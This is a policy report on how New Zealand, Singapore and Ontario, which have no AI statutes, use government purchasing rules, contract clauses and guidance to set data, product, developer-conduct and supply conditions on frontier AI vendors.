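# How small jurisdictions without AI statutes use government purchasing to govern frontier AI models

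## How governments buy AI models, and which ones rely on buying instead of law

Procurement is the process by which a government chooses, contracts for and manages what it buys. In the last few years, governments have begun to buy access to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A small number of companies, mostly American and Chinese, train these models. Some of the governments buying access have an AI statute, meaning a law passed specifically to regulate AI across the economy. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act. New Zealand, Singapore and Canada's provinces have no such law, but they do have purchasing rules, guidance for their own officials, contract conditions and non-binding agreements with AI companies. This report examines what governments without an AI statute can demand as customers.

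Writing about British economic policy from the late 1970s onward, the legal scholar Terence Daintith distinguished *imperium*, governing by legal command, from *dominium*, governing by the use of the government's wealth through grants, loans and contracts. An AI statute is imperium and binds every company within its scope, including those that want nothing from the government. Officials can usually adopt a safety condition in a contract, which is a form of dominium, without asking the legislature and can revise it at the next purchase, but it binds only companies that choose to sell on those terms.

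### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a ministry wants software that summarises letters from the public. Officials start by writing a statement of need, which sets out what the tool is for, whose information it will handle and what happens if it gets a letter wrong. A safety condition is easiest to impose at this stage, because the ministry can rule out a use before any vendor has a stake in it. A vendor here is any company that sells AI to a government, whether or not it trained the model. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how the province's ministries complete an AI Workbook with a preliminary risk assessment, one executive committee endorses the project, and a second body approves it.

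Next, officials do market research, asking vendors what products exist, what they cost and on what terms they sell them. Neither side commits to anything at this stage, but the answers shape the rest of the purchase. A buyer who learns that no vendor will accept a condition will probably leave it out of the tender.

*How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024) describes two ways the purchase can then proceed. The agency may publish a request for proposals and judge the bids against evaluation criteria, some pass-fail and some scored. Or it may pursue a "sole-source" purchase from one named supplier, in which case it has no competing bids to compare and has to negotiate for its conditions.

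When a safety condition is scored instead of pass-fail, a vendor can make up for a low score with points earned elsewhere. This was possible in Ontario's purchase of AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the notes. The provincial purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, first had vendors attest to their own compliance with requirements such as security controls. It then scored them out of 530 points and approved those with at least 371. A vendor's presence in Ontario was worth up to 159 points, system security 63, the accuracy of the medical notes 20 and controls against bias 10. No criterion had a minimum score, so a bidder with zero for security, accuracy and bias could still have reached 437 points and been approved. The auditor recommended heavier weights and minimum scores.

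Scoring also depends on what vendors will disclose. Polsky and Doty report that one seller of translation software refused to give an agency its accuracy figure, saying it was proprietary. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 150 American local, county and state agencies led by the city of San José, responded to this sort of problem with a standard fact sheet. During the purchase, the vendor uses it to state how it trained and tested the system, how well the system performs and what biases it has.

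After choosing a winner at the award stage, the agency can still turn to the runner-up until it signs the contract. This is its last chance to insist on a missing document, such as a security assessment, while the vendor could still lose the deal. The contract then sets the vendor's obligations. A claim made in a bid may be hard to enforce unless the contract repeats it, so the GovAI Coalition also wrote standard clauses that require the vendor to keep its fact sheet accurate throughout the contract.

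The monitoring stage matters more for AI than for most purchases because a vendor can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. The last step in Ontario's official diagram of an AI project is called post-endorsement tracking, but at the time of the audit, the responsible ministry had not yet decided who would do it, how, or by when.

The last stage is renewal or exit. At renewal, a buyer can ask for conditions it failed to get the first time, if it could plausibly leave. Whether it could leave depends on terms agreed years earlier, such as the right to export its data in a usable form and a notice period before the service stops.

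Many agencies skip most of these steps. Under a framework agreement, a central body negotiates a contract once and many agencies then buy under it. New Zealand calls its version "all-of-government". Canadian governments also keep vendor-of-record lists, or lists of pre-approved suppliers. The scribe competition produced one with 20 vendors. Central buying gives a small clinic conditions it could never have negotiated alone, but leaves it poorly placed to add any that the central body forgot. Ontario's list was optional, so health-care providers could still buy a scribe from a vendor that Supply Ontario had never examined.

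### Four routes from the developer to the public servant

Government contracts for AI models are often not with the developer, the company that decides how to train, test and release the model. An agency signs with the developer only when it buys directly, for example by taking out a business subscription with OpenAI or Anthropic.

An agency can also use a model through a cloud platform, a rented computing service that may already run the agency's websites and databases. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer other companies' models this way alongside their own. The agency's contract is with the cloud provider or a reseller. The cloud provider can promise a lot about where data is stored and who can see it, but little about how another company trains its models.

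When an AI model comes as a feature of office software, the agency signs with the software's maker or a reseller, often under a licence that predates the feature. Ontario's public service uses Microsoft Copilot Chat on these terms. Microsoft is the vendor, though it has relied heavily on models that OpenAI trained. The agency may never hold a separate competition for a model added to existing software, so the model may not go through the evaluation stage.

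Governments are furthest removed from a model's developer when they buy specialist products, such as medical scribes or case-management systems. The vendor signs the contract with the government but may rent the model from a developer or cloud provider on terms the government has not seen. The government's main tool is then a flow-down clause, which obliges the vendor to impose the same duty on its own suppliers. A small software company may have little success persuading a frontier developer to accept new duties.

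Public servants can also use a model without a purchase, by opening a free chatbot in a browser. The auditor found that Copilot Chat accounted for about 6% of Ontario staff's use of generative AI websites between April and August 2025. The other 94% was on other popular sites, which the contract conditions on Copilot did not cover.

### Whom each instrument binds

Guidance binds officials, not vendors, if it binds anyone. Ontario's AI Directive, for instance, instructs ministries to select products trained on representative data. The province bought an identity-checking service that uses facial recognition, although the vendor's own 2022 test report described its test group of 214 people as "too small". The auditor faulted the ministry for not challenging the report, but the vendor had not violated the directive, which was not addressed to vendors.

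Evaluation criteria affect bidders only during the bidding. A company that ignores them loses points or drops out. The criteria also constrain the buyer, since a losing bidder may have grounds to complain if the agency departs from what it published.

Contract terms bind the vendor. If it breaks them, the government can withhold payment, claim damages or terminate, depending on what the contract allows. The terms do not bind a developer that has not signed, so whether they apply to the developer depends on how the government buys the model.

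A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a signed statement of intent that neither side can usually enforce in court. Governments sign MOUs partly because they can cover subjects that don't fit well in a purchase order, such as sharing research on dangerous capabilities. A company that abandons an MOU risks embarrassment and the loss of some goodwill.

### Four kinds of commitment

Governments ask AI vendors for quite different things under the single heading of safety, and success with one says little about success with another.

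A data commitment is a promise about storing, using, retaining or disclosing the buyer's data. Under Ontario's agreement with Microsoft, data that staff enter into Copilot Chat stays in Canada, and other organisations cannot access it.

A product commitment concerns the accuracy, security, testing or settings of what the vendor supplies. For example, the GovAI Coalition's clauses require the vendor to demonstrate that it manages bias in its system effectively.

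Developer-conduct commitments cover how a developer trains, tests, secures and releases its models, including whether it reports dangerous capabilities and incidents. In October 2026 Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K Shanmugam, said that Singapore and several other countries had asked frontier AI companies for greater transparency and co-operation on future threats, according to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026). That request did not itself commit the companies to anything. Developers do publish such commitments voluntarily, but they can also revise them on their own initiative. *AI clash raises important questions for New Zealand*, by Sims and Jayasuriya, gives the example of Anthropic, which had promised not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate.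 In 2026, without giving its New Zealand customers a say, the company replaced that promise with public commitments, regular risk reports and, in some cases, independent review.

A supply commitment is a vendor's promise to keep a model available, or to give notice before ending access. For example, a contract might require six months' warning before the vendor retires a model. Such a commitment protects an agency that has built a service around the model, but it does not make the model safer.

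The distinction buyers most easily overlook is between a product and its developer's conduct. An AI scribe that takes accurate notes may run on a model whose developer has tested it poorly for dangerous uses, and checking the notes will not reveal that.

### The legal position in December 2026

In jurisdictions without an AI statute, privacy, consumer, employment and human rights law still cover much of what a government or company might do with a model, and a few newer provisions explicitly mention automated systems. But these jurisdictions generally have no law requiring the developer of a frontier model to test it, secure it or report what it can do.

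New Zealand fits the description most closely. It has no AI statute, and its 2025 strategy takes what Sims and Jayasuriya call a light-touch approach, relying on existing privacy, consumer protection and human rights law. In September 2026 the opposition promised an AI office and a new online safety regulator, according to RNZ's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026). The final count of the November election left the governing coalition short of a majority and the prime minister, Christopher Luxon, needing support from the small Opportunity Party, as Reuters reported in *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026). AI policy under the next government was therefore still unsettled at the end of November.

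Singapore legislates on particular harms. In a written answer to Parliament on 7 July 2026, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information cited a law against online crime that police can use to disrupt AI-enabled scams, a forthcoming workplace fairness law that will cover employers' AI tools, and an election law against digitally manipulated content of candidates (MDDI (2026)). Singapore also has guidelines for sectors such as finance and health, which the ministry said may not be compulsory at first. In September the minister, Josephine Teo, raised the idea of AI safety regulation (AsiaOne, *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026)), and by 6 October the government was considering tighter controls on risky applications (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026)).

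Ontario fits the description only in part, because it has a law that covers AI. Its *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* provides for public bodies to disclose their use of AI, manage its risks and have a person oversee it. These duties apply only to the bodies and circumstances that a regulation names. The province filed two regulations in March 2026, on cyber security and on children's data, and Hicks Morley's *Human Resources Legislative Update* (2026) noted that neither dealt with AI. In September, the OECD's policy database entry, *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026), still described what would follow "if regulations are approved". Christopher Parsons of the provincial privacy commissioner's office has called the Act "no more than an empty shell", as Urosevic (2026) reported in *Ontario’s AI Law is an ‘empty shell’, privacy watchdog warns*. Even with AI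 regulations in place, the Act would impose duties on public bodies and none on vendors. It is command, in Daintith's terms, but it commands only the public sector, so the government must still use purchasing to get what it wants from a developer. The Act would, however, cover some AI use that purchasing cannot, because its definition of "use" includes publicly available systems such as free browser chatbots.

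Quebec is a partial fit for another reason. Its 2021 privacy reform, Law 25, requires public bodies and companies to tell people when a decision about them is exclusively automated, and to explain it on request. Alberta's newer public-sector privacy act also has notice rules for automated systems, while British Columbia relies on a general privacy statute. Among the smaller provinces, Saskatchewan introduced a bill on deceptive AI content in November 2026 and described it as the first of its kind in Canada (Kervin, 2026, *Saskatchewan introduces bill targeting deceptive AI content*). Federal law could still change the position of all these provinces. Ottawa's last attempt at an AI statute lapsed in January 2025, and a consultation on AI transparency took submissions until 23 September 2026. According to the law firm Miller Thomson, the consultation's possible results include legislation,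 voluntary codes and new requirements for government procurement.

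## What New Zealand's rules ask of agencies and AI vendors

New Zealand's government has published a good deal about how its agencies should use AI. Most of it comes from the Government Chief Digital Officer, who leads digital policy across the public service, and the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), which oversees government purchasing. Nearly all the expectations in these documents apply to agencies, and most are voluntary. The duties that bind vendors are in contracts, only some of which are public.

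### The framework and the guidance

The New Zealand government's top-level guidance for agencies is the *Public Service AI Framework*, first issued in early 2025. Its five principles are inclusive and sustainable development, human-centred values, transparency and explainability, safety and security, and accountability. Officials took them from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The government encourages agencies to follow the framework but describes it as "not binding".

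Guidance on generative AI followed in February 2025. In its overview, the Government Chief Digital Officer makes agencies ultimately responsible for how they adopt these systems and what they use them for. The guidance's firmest instruction, which the law firm Bell Gully explained in *Government releases guidance for the responsible use and adoption of Generative AI*, is that agencies should certify and accredit every generative AI system under the New Zealand Information Security Manual before letting staff use it.

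Accreditation affects vendors indirectly. An agency cannot assess a system without knowing what information the system can reach and who else will see that information, so it has a reason to demand security documents and to reject the system if the vendor doesn't provide them. But accreditation covers the system as the agency would run it, not how the developer tested the underlying model.

The Chief Digital Officer also publishes optional practical aids, described in *About the AI Toolkit*. In April 2026 there were only two: advice on record-keeping and a template, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, for agencies writing their own internal rules. Under the template, staff must review whatever AI tools produce. They may not enter customers' personal information into the tools without specific controls, or let the tools contribute materially to a decision that could go against an individual.

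These are real safeguards, and an agency can adopt them without any vendor's permission. They limit what the agency does with a model but don't change the model. They also depend on the agency adopting a policy, and Pennington (2026) reported in *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended* that MBIE itself abandoned work on one in March 2026.

### What agencies should do when they buy

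*Procurement and GenAI*, the purchasing page of the New Zealand government's generative AI guidance, says an agency should first ask whether AI is the best solution. The agency should then study the market, including each supplier's reputation, prices and supply-chain risks, write evaluation criteria that state preconditions explicitly and include an exit strategy, and manage the contract throughout its life. The page recommends methods such as competitive dialogue, in which a buyer discusses its needs with several bidders before they make final offers. Those discussions could be a good time to find out which safety conditions vendors will accept.

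The guidance advises agencies to consider whether a contract "might" need commercial protections. It does not specify which ones, and in January 2026, almost a year after it came out, the page still had no clauses of its own. The page links to seven guides from outside the New Zealand government, including publications by the British government, the World Economic Forum and the Tony Blair Institute. An official could probably assemble decent clauses from these, but each agency would have to do so separately, and a vendor could tell each of them that no other agency had asked for the same thing.

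*Cover Briefing*, a business ministry briefing from about 2024, says that about 140 agencies must apply the Government Procurement Rules and that roughly 3,000 other bodies, including schools, councils and state-owned enterprises, are only encouraged to. The current fifth edition took effect in December 2025. The Rules mostly govern how an agency runs a purchase, such as when it must advertise and how it must treat bidders. They leave the safety criteria for an AI model to the agency.

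Rule 8 does tell agencies to value economic benefit to New Zealand. Ontario similarly gave AI scribe vendors points for having a presence in the province. A foreign developer might offer more local jobs or training to do well on the economic benefit criterion, but testing its models more carefully would not improve its standing there.

The government also provides a Government Model Contract for routine, low-risk purchases. Its standard terms cover matters that arise with any supplier, such as confidentiality, intellectual property and termination. An agency that wants an AI-specific duty, such as notice before the vendor changes the model, has to add it to the contract.

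### A list of clauses for regulators

In 2026, the Ministry for Regulation published more specific advice in *Procure with purpose*, a two-page guide for public bodies that regulate others. The guide advises them to ask a vendor, before signing, where it holds data and who can access it, how it tests, updates and monitors the model, and, where relevant, where the training data came from. They should also ask what the vendor will promise in the contract about bias and continuing performance.

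The ministry then lists subjects for clauses:

- performance measures and audit rights
- security standards
- monitoring and reporting
- updates and decommissioning
- the location of stored data
- the agency's ability to move its data and keep using outputs made from it
- the transfer of knowledge, and an exit plan, if the relationship ends
- protection against large price increases

The ministry singles out price because the cost of models "at the frontier of capability" can change considerably. It recommends either a contract that fixes the price or one that keeps the right to leave.

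This list covers much more than the earlier purchasing page, but it consists of headings, and the wording is the hard part to negotiate. "Audit rights", for instance, could mean that the agency may inspect the developer's test records, or only that the vendor will send it a summary once a year. The ministry concedes that vendors rarely give access to a model's internal workings, and it advises buyers to focus on what the system produces in practice. It sets a higher standard for tools that inform decisions about people's rights. The vendor should be able to explain why the system produces its outputs, and if it can't, the product may be unsuitable. This standard could be hard to meet with a frontier model, since developers themselves often cannot fully explain a particular output.

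### The all-of-government agreements

Public servants get much of the AI they use through agreements that others negotiated. Eight companies hold all-of-government agreements, according to the New Zealand Institute of International Affairs' *'Future of work' on agenda*. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft have cloud agreements of this type, and the government describes Microsoft's in the most detail.

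The Department of Internal Affairs' *Microsoft Cloud, Software and Services Agreement* describes a deal that the department negotiated with Microsoft on behalf of all eligible agencies, using a dedicated team with financial analysts, outside lawyers and a specialist in Microsoft's contracts. An agency that wants to join signs a memorandum with the department, but this memorandum places no duty on Microsoft. The agency then enrols through one of six resellers and pays an administration fee of 1.75% of what it spends. Depending on the purchase, it may also have to run its own competition under the Procurement Rules. The agreement runs for three years with an option for three more, which the department has taken up.

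The agreement covers products including Copilot for Microsoft 365, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. An agency can therefore add a frontier model to software it already has, on centrally agreed terms. If another company trained the model, that company is not a party to the agreement.

The department's public summary covers licences, discounts and fees but includes no terms on AI. It does not mention where Copilot processes data, which models it uses or how much warning agencies get when Microsoft replaces one. The agreement itself may well cover some of this, as Ontario's covers data location. Data location matters in New Zealand because, according to NZIIA, Microsoft has served the government mostly from data centres in Australia. Without the agreement's text, neither the public nor other small governments can tell what terms the central negotiating team secured.

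Agencies can also buy through an online catalogue, which the government describes in *Marketplace*. Anyone may browse it, but only designated agency staff can see all the prices and terms of supply. Tarre (2026) reported in *Workday joins New Zealand government digital marketplace* that Workday, which makes payroll and personnel software, joined in August 2026. Vendors are vetted at entry, but each agency remains responsible for its own security assurance, according to the Department of Internal Affairs' *What new agencies need to know*.

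The clearest binding duties on vendors in any of these documents are in the one public set of Marketplace terms, the Department of Internal Affairs' *Collaborative Marketplace Agreement* (2020). It covers consultancy and managed services (services that a vendor runs on an agency's behalf). The department wrote it before the generative AI boom and did not have AI in mind. A vendor planning to change a service must consider whether the change would weaken the service's security controls, compliance with standards or certifications. If so, the vendor must inform the department and follow its reasonable directions. If the vendor refuses, the department can lower the service's security rating or remove it from the catalogue.

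A vendor that replaced one model with another would have to report the change if it weakened security, but might not have to if the new model only gave worse answers.

The terms on ending a service are weaker. A vendor may stop a service if a material element becomes obsolete or loses its supplier's support, provided there is no reasonable alternative. It may also withdraw a service that is no longer viable. In either case it must use "all reasonable endeavours" to give agencies at least a month's notice. If a developer retires a model, a small vendor that depends on it could therefore end its service to an agency within weeks. The two sides may amend the terms, so an agency that needs more notice can negotiate for it.

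### What this amounts to for vendors

The table sorts the vendor duties in these documents by the kind of commitment each would create. "Recommended" means officials suggest that an agency seek the term, so it binds a vendor only if the vendor agrees to it in a contract.

| Commitment | What the vendor would promise | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Where it stores data; the agency's ability to move data and keep using outputs | Recommended to regulators by the Ministry for Regulation |
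| Product | Performance, limits on bias, security standards, monitoring, audit rights | Recommended to regulators by the Ministry for Regulation |
| Product | Reporting changes that weaken security, standards or certifications | Binding on consultancy and managed-service vendors under the Department of Internal Affairs terms of 2020 |
| Developer conduct | Nothing; officials suggest only questions about testing and training data | No duty |
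| Supply | Exit and transition help; protection against large price rises | Recommended to regulators by the Ministry for Regulation |
| Supply | Reasonable endeavours to give one month's notice of ending a service | Binding on the same vendors under the Department of Internal Affairs terms |

The gap on developer conduct exists at least partly because agencies buy for their own needs. The suggested questions about testing and training data touch on how a developer works, but they are meant to establish whether a product suits a particular agency. An agency buying a tool to summarise letters has little reason of its own to ask whether the underlying model could help somebody design a weapon. That risk falls on the whole country, or on other countries, and no individual purchaser is responsible for considering it.

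MBIE's *AI procurement checklist*, written for private businesses, advises buyers to ask about a supplier's incident response plans. It also advises them to tell suppliers about faults and incidents, which helps the developer fix its product. But the checklist has no matching item for developers to tell customers about incidents elsewhere, such as a security breach at the developer's laboratory.

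### The work programme to 2027

The New Zealand government's *Public Service AI Work Programme* could fill some of these gaps. Alvaro (2026) covered it in January in *New Zealand unveils AI efficiency program for public service industry*. The programme has 15 initiatives and runs to 2027, and its stated aim is to speed up the safe and responsible use of AI in the public service. Four of the initiatives concern vendors.

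One proposal would create AI categories in the Marketplace. If the government attached AI terms to these categories, every vendor seeking a listing would have to accept the same terms, and no agency would have to ask for them alone. Another proposal is an assurance model, a standard way for agencies to check AI systems in use. In an earlier *AI assurance report* for Internal Affairs, university advisers reviewed the options and asked who should carry out the tests. The model would add less if vendors tested their own products than if independent testers did.

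The government also plans standardised certification for AI safety and security. Its one-sentence published description leaves unclear whether the certificate would cover a product, an agency's use of it or the company that trained the model. The fourth initiative is a set of strategic agreements with AI suppliers. Officials say these are meant to boost adoption and get cost-effective solutions, but they would also be the natural place to ask for promises about developer conduct, because they would put officials in direct contact with the companies.

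Little of this was visible by early December 2026. The toolkit contained the two items described above. The Government Chief Digital Officer's overview still listed the assurance model and a panel of expert advisers as future support. In July the New Zealand government's Marketplace page, parts of which dated from March 2025, showed open channels for software, consultancy and managed services but none for AI. Agencies could still buy AI there as ordinary software. There was no sign that the certification scheme had launched or of a signed strategic agreement, though the programme had another year to run.

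It is also unclear who in government is thinking about vendors as a group. The work programme names the Public Service Commissioner as one of its three backers. But when someone requested papers on AI procurement and supplier selection, the Public Service Commission replied on 29 June that it held no such information (*Official Information Act Request*, 2026).

### The argument over firmer rules

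Cabinet agreed on "light-touch, proportionate and risk-based" regulation, according to the New Zealand government's framework. Under that decision, ministers should consider further intervention only to unlock innovation or address acute risks, and should prefer existing mechanisms to a standalone AI Act.

The case for this rests partly on New Zealand's position as a user of models built elsewhere. News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026) reports that the national strategy of July 2025 describes the country as a "sophisticated adopter" of such models. Penny Simmonds, technology spokesperson for the governing National Party, called the strategy proportionate to the risks and warned against regulating "hypothetical scenarios". She wanted the country to be a fast follower of good practice abroad and opposed a separate AI office. David Seymour, leader of the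 coalition partner ACT, questioned the need for Labour's proposed online safety regulator when the Department of Internal Affairs already had one, but he wanted somebody in government to monitor developments overseas.

A New Zealand statute might have little effect on how an American company trains its models, and existing privacy and consumer law already covers many of the harms that a public service chatbot could cause. But following other countries works less well for a buyer than for a lawmaker. New Zealand may benefit without acting when a foreign regulator makes a developer test its models, but a contract term that another government negotiates protects that government, and New Zealand has to ask for the same term to get it.

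Critics mainly object that the rules are voluntary. The Conversation's *‘Polyanna policy’* (2026) compares the risks with those of Robodebt, the Australian scheme that used automated calculations to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients, and argues that voluntary guidelines cannot prevent such systemic harm. *Re-Engineering New Zealand Government Guidance for Trustworthy AI System Delivery*, by Bocacao, Knott and Lensen, proposes reworking the guidance so that agencies can deliver trustworthy systems. Tukaki (2026), in *Calls Grow for New Zealand to Establish a National Office of AI*, reports that calls for such an office grew in July 2026 after Australia announced its own AI agency.

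The opposition Labour Party took up the idea in *Making AI work for NZ* (2026), promising an Office of AI with a senior minister accountable for the work, and clear standards to keep people answerable for decisions that affect others' lives. Labour accused National of leaving too many decisions to large technology companies. The Greens went further, News Wire reports, proposing public registers of the AI systems agencies use, audits of high-risk algorithms, and an office that would grow into an independent commission. They also wanted research into locally built language models, to reduce dependence on foreign vendors.

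Most of the public-service provisions in these plans would bind agencies, as the existing guidance tries to do. The plans matter to vendors mainly because of the office they propose. A central body with a budget and technical staff could draft one set of AI clauses and negotiate them directly with the companies. Neither it nor a National-led government would need an AI statute to do this. The Procurement Rules already bind the main agencies and are the kind of existing mechanism Cabinet prefers. Ministers could add a short list of mandatory AI terms to them without departing from their own light-touch policy. It is unclear whether frontier developers would accept those terms.

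The election of 7 November 2026 did not settle the argument. MacManus (2026) reported in *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?* that the governing parties won 65 of 130 seats, the three opposition parties 58 and the centrist Opportunity Party seven. Labour and its allies could not reach a majority even with Opportunity's support, so a Labour-led Office of AI looks unlikely in this parliament. On 30 November Christopher Luxon was still caretaker prime minister and in talks with Opportunity. Oliver (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, thought a government unlikely before the new year. Cabinet's light-touch decision was still in place.

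## What Singapore's rules and contracts ask of AI vendors

Singapore's ministers describe firmer conditions on AI vendors than those in New Zealand's guidance, but outsiders can check very few of them. The government publishes little of its internal procurement manual, and ministers have not named the companies involved when MPs asked. The public information comes from parliamentary replies, speeches, strategy documents and the websites of the teams that build the government's software. These sources cover the subjects of contract clauses, but not their wording, how officials score AI bids, or what happens to a vendor that breaks a term.

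The general purchasing test is public. In *FY2026 MOF Committee of Supply Debate Speech*, Huang (2026) said the government chooses solutions that provide value for money, and that costs and benefits can include economic, social and environmental outcomes. Officials could count safety among the benefits, but the test does not require them to.

### Conditions on data

The most detailed account of the contracts dates from January 2024, when Josephine Teo, the minister responsible for digital policy, answered questions from two MPs. One of them, Gerald Giam of the opposition Workers' Party, published the exchange (Giam, *Preventing disclosure of confidential data through ChatGPT*). Teo said that agencies keep highly sensitive data and applications off the internet. For other sensitive data, they may adapt an open-source model but must run it on government computers. They may use company-owned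 and company-managed models only for less sensitive work.

Contracts for those company-run models include non-retention clauses, under which the vendor does not keep the government's data, and "limitations on the use of data to train other products or models". Teo did not say whether these limitations are a complete ban or a ban with exceptions. Giam had also asked which companies had signed non-disclosure agreements and how the government checked compliance. Teo named no companies and referred only to "governance measures".

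MDDI (2026), Teo's ministry, confirmed in July that the same approach still applied, with stricter technical and contractual safeguards for more sensitive data. In April, MDDI (2026) had said that agencies follow the principle of least privilege, under which a vendor can access only the data it needs for its task. The ministry expects vendors to encrypt data and control who can log in, and it may require them to keep sensitive data in a particular place. It also said that officials continuously monitor vendors' compliance and carry out regular security assessments, but it gave no results.

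The government gives commercial AI coding assistants to contractors that write its software. Lau (2026) said in *Speech by MOS Jasmin Lau at the Committee of Supply Debate 2026* that standards for secure development, safe AI use and data protection govern how contractors use these tools. These further duties fall on the contractor, not on the company that trained the coding model.

A residency condition can also limit the buyer's choice of models. In October 2026 Anthropic was still working to bring its most advanced models "on soil" in Singapore and had no date for doing so (Young and Yeo, 2026, *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*). Until then, an agency that had to keep its data in the country would presumably have had to use a different model.

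### When foreign law overrides the contract

Andre Low, also of the Workers' Party, asked in April 2026 what would happen if a foreign government ordered a vendor to hand over Singaporean citizens' data. Low raised the US Cloud Act, which lets American law enforcement demand data from American technology companies wherever they store it. Jasmin Lau, then a minister of state, conceded that such legislation could reach Singapore government data and "can override contractual obligations", according to The Online Citizen's *Foreign laws may override contracts protecting Singapore government data, Parliament told* (2026).

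Lau replied that the government does not rely on contracts alone. The strength of this answer depends on the safeguard. Data residency does little against the Cloud Act, which applies wherever the data is stored. Encryption protects stored data if the vendor doesn't hold the key, but a vendor running an ordinary hosted model has to process readable text. Non-retention is more useful, because a company that has kept nothing has little to hand over. But it is also a contractual promise, and a customer would find it hard to verify.

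The strongest protection is to run the model where the vendor cannot see the data. Teo's rule on open-source models does this, and so does a newer arrangement with Google. GovInsider's *Singapore government first in Asia to deploy agentic AI* reports that GovTech, the government's technology agency, and two security-related agencies can run Google's Gemini models in data centres with no connection to the public internet. The US government could still order Google to stop supplying or supporting the models, but Google would not hold users' conversations with them.

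### The home affairs ministry's audits

Low also asked whether security agencies commission independent audits of the algorithms in predictive software they buy, and whether the government can verify a vendor's methods before relying on them. K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, replied that the ministry evaluates all such software, including the underlying third-party algorithms, against its own AI governance framework. MHA's *Independent audits and verification of algorithms used in third-party predictive analytics* (2026) says that "independent assessments and audits" take place before and after deployment.

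This is a stronger statement than anything in New Zealand's purchasing guidance. If the ministry does evaluate every vendor's algorithm, vendors must be giving it enough access or losing the sale. But Shanmugam did not say whether the auditors are an outside firm, another agency or a separate team within the ministry. He also did not say whether they see a vendor's code and test records or only try out the finished product, and he did not directly answer the question about verifying methods.

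The audits check compliance with the ministry's framework. They give the ministry assurance, possibly good assurance, but the public cannot treat them as independent without knowing who conducts them and what they find.

### Pair Chat and the replaceable model

Singapore has an advantage over many small buyers because it builds much of its AI software itself and buys only the underlying model. GovInsider's *An infrastructure-first approach as key to scaling public sector AI* describes how GovTech builds shared platforms for a public sector of about 150,000 people, so that each agency does not have to run its own procurement. Officials had used one of these platforms, AIBots, to make more than 31,000 chatbots by May 2026, according to the government's *NAIS update*, a revision of its national AI strategy.

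The best-documented example is Pair Chat, a general assistant for public officers built by Open Government Products (OGP), a team within GovTech. Officers type a question or attach a document, and Pair sends the text to a model and displays the answer. Logins, document connections and custom assistants are all part of Pair, so OGP can replace the model without changing them.

It has done so several times. Open Government Products built Pair in the second quarter of 2023 with connections to OpenAI's models, through Microsoft's Azure cloud, and to Google's PaLM. In the third quarter of 2024 it moved Pair to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it judged to perform better. GovInsider later reported that Pair was running on Claude Sonnet 4. In about 15 months, the team had used models from three developers in one product. GovTech has taken a similar approach to chatbots for the public, which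 its representatives called "engine-agnostic" in GovInsider's *Is it time to say goodbye to ‘Ask Jamie’?*

Pair's design gives Singapore much of the protection that a notice clause would, without needing the developer's consent. If Anthropic retired the model behind Pair, OGP could connect another, and officials would keep their assistant. No Singaporean minister has described any notice period for AI models, and there may not be one. By comparison, New Zealand's published Marketplace terms require a vendor ending a service only to make reasonable endeavours to give a month's notice.

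Changing models still takes some work, because instructions that produce good answers from one model may produce worse ones from another, and agencies had built over 7,700 custom assistants on Pair by May 2026. OGP has prepared for this with Pair Rome, which tests how well a model handles Singaporean public officers' work. A buyer with its own tests can compare a new model with the old one without relying on developers' claims, which also makes up for some missing product commitments.

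The same design helps with data conditions. Open Government Products' *Empowering Singapore's public officers with AI* states that model providers do not log what officials enter, and that Pair is cleared for information up to "Restricted / Sensitive Normal". GovTech limited officials to public data when they used ChatGPT directly, which gives them a reason to choose Pair, the tool covered by the government's conditions. In Ontario, by contrast, most staff use of generative AI websites in mid-2025 was on sites not covered by the province's contract.

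Because Pair's models are replaceable, Singapore can choose the best terms on offer, but it can't get a term that no developer offers. If every frontier developer refused to report security breaches to foreign customers, switching Pair to another developer would not help. The threat of leaving might persuade a developer to offer more, but Pair is a small account. Open Government Products' *Pair* reports 94,559 monthly users and a total cost of $2.95 million for one quarter. About 75% of that was infrastructure, which presumably includes the models. Infrastructure costs had risen 49% since the previous quarter although the number of users had fallen, so the ability to switch had not kept costs down.

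Having several suppliers also helps little if one foreign government can cut off all of them. Every model OGP has named in Pair's history is American. The Straits Times' *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?* (2026), a column by Roy Ka-Wei Lee, recommended keeping smaller local or open models ready for routine questions, so that a public service would slow down instead of collapsing. Lee suggested SEA-LION, Singapore's family of open models for Southeast Asian languages, as one fallback. After a US order cut off two Anthropic models in June 2026, MDDI (2026) told Parliament that the government planned to keep partnerships with multiple providers.

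GovInsider doubts that other countries could easily copy Singapore's approach, because it depended on unusual political continuity and central control. That may be true of the whole system of shared platforms. But eight people worked on Pair in the quarter that OGP reported, and a province or a country the size of New Zealand could afford a team of that size.

### A voluntary mark becomes a condition of sale

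Singapore has gone further in cybersecurity by turning a voluntary standard into a purchasing requirement. The Cyber Security Agency created the Cyber Trust Mark to certify organisations with good security practices. The mark has five tiers, each covering 10 to 22 areas of practice, and an organisation picks the tier that suits its risks. According to MDDI's *CSA to Raise Cybersecurity Standards for Critical Information Infrastructure Owners (Factsheet)* (2026), the agency extended the mark in 2025 to cover the security of AI systems.

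That year, officials said they were considering requiring either this mark or a simpler one, Cyber Essentials, from vendors bidding for government work involving sensitive data or systems (Baker McKenzie, 2025). In March 2026, *Speech by SMS Tan Kiat How at the Committee of Supply Debate* (Tan, 2026) announced that GovTech would require the Cyber Trust Mark's standards from vendors that manage critical systems and sensitive government data. The change is due to take effect in stages over two years, and consultations were still under way at the time of the speech.

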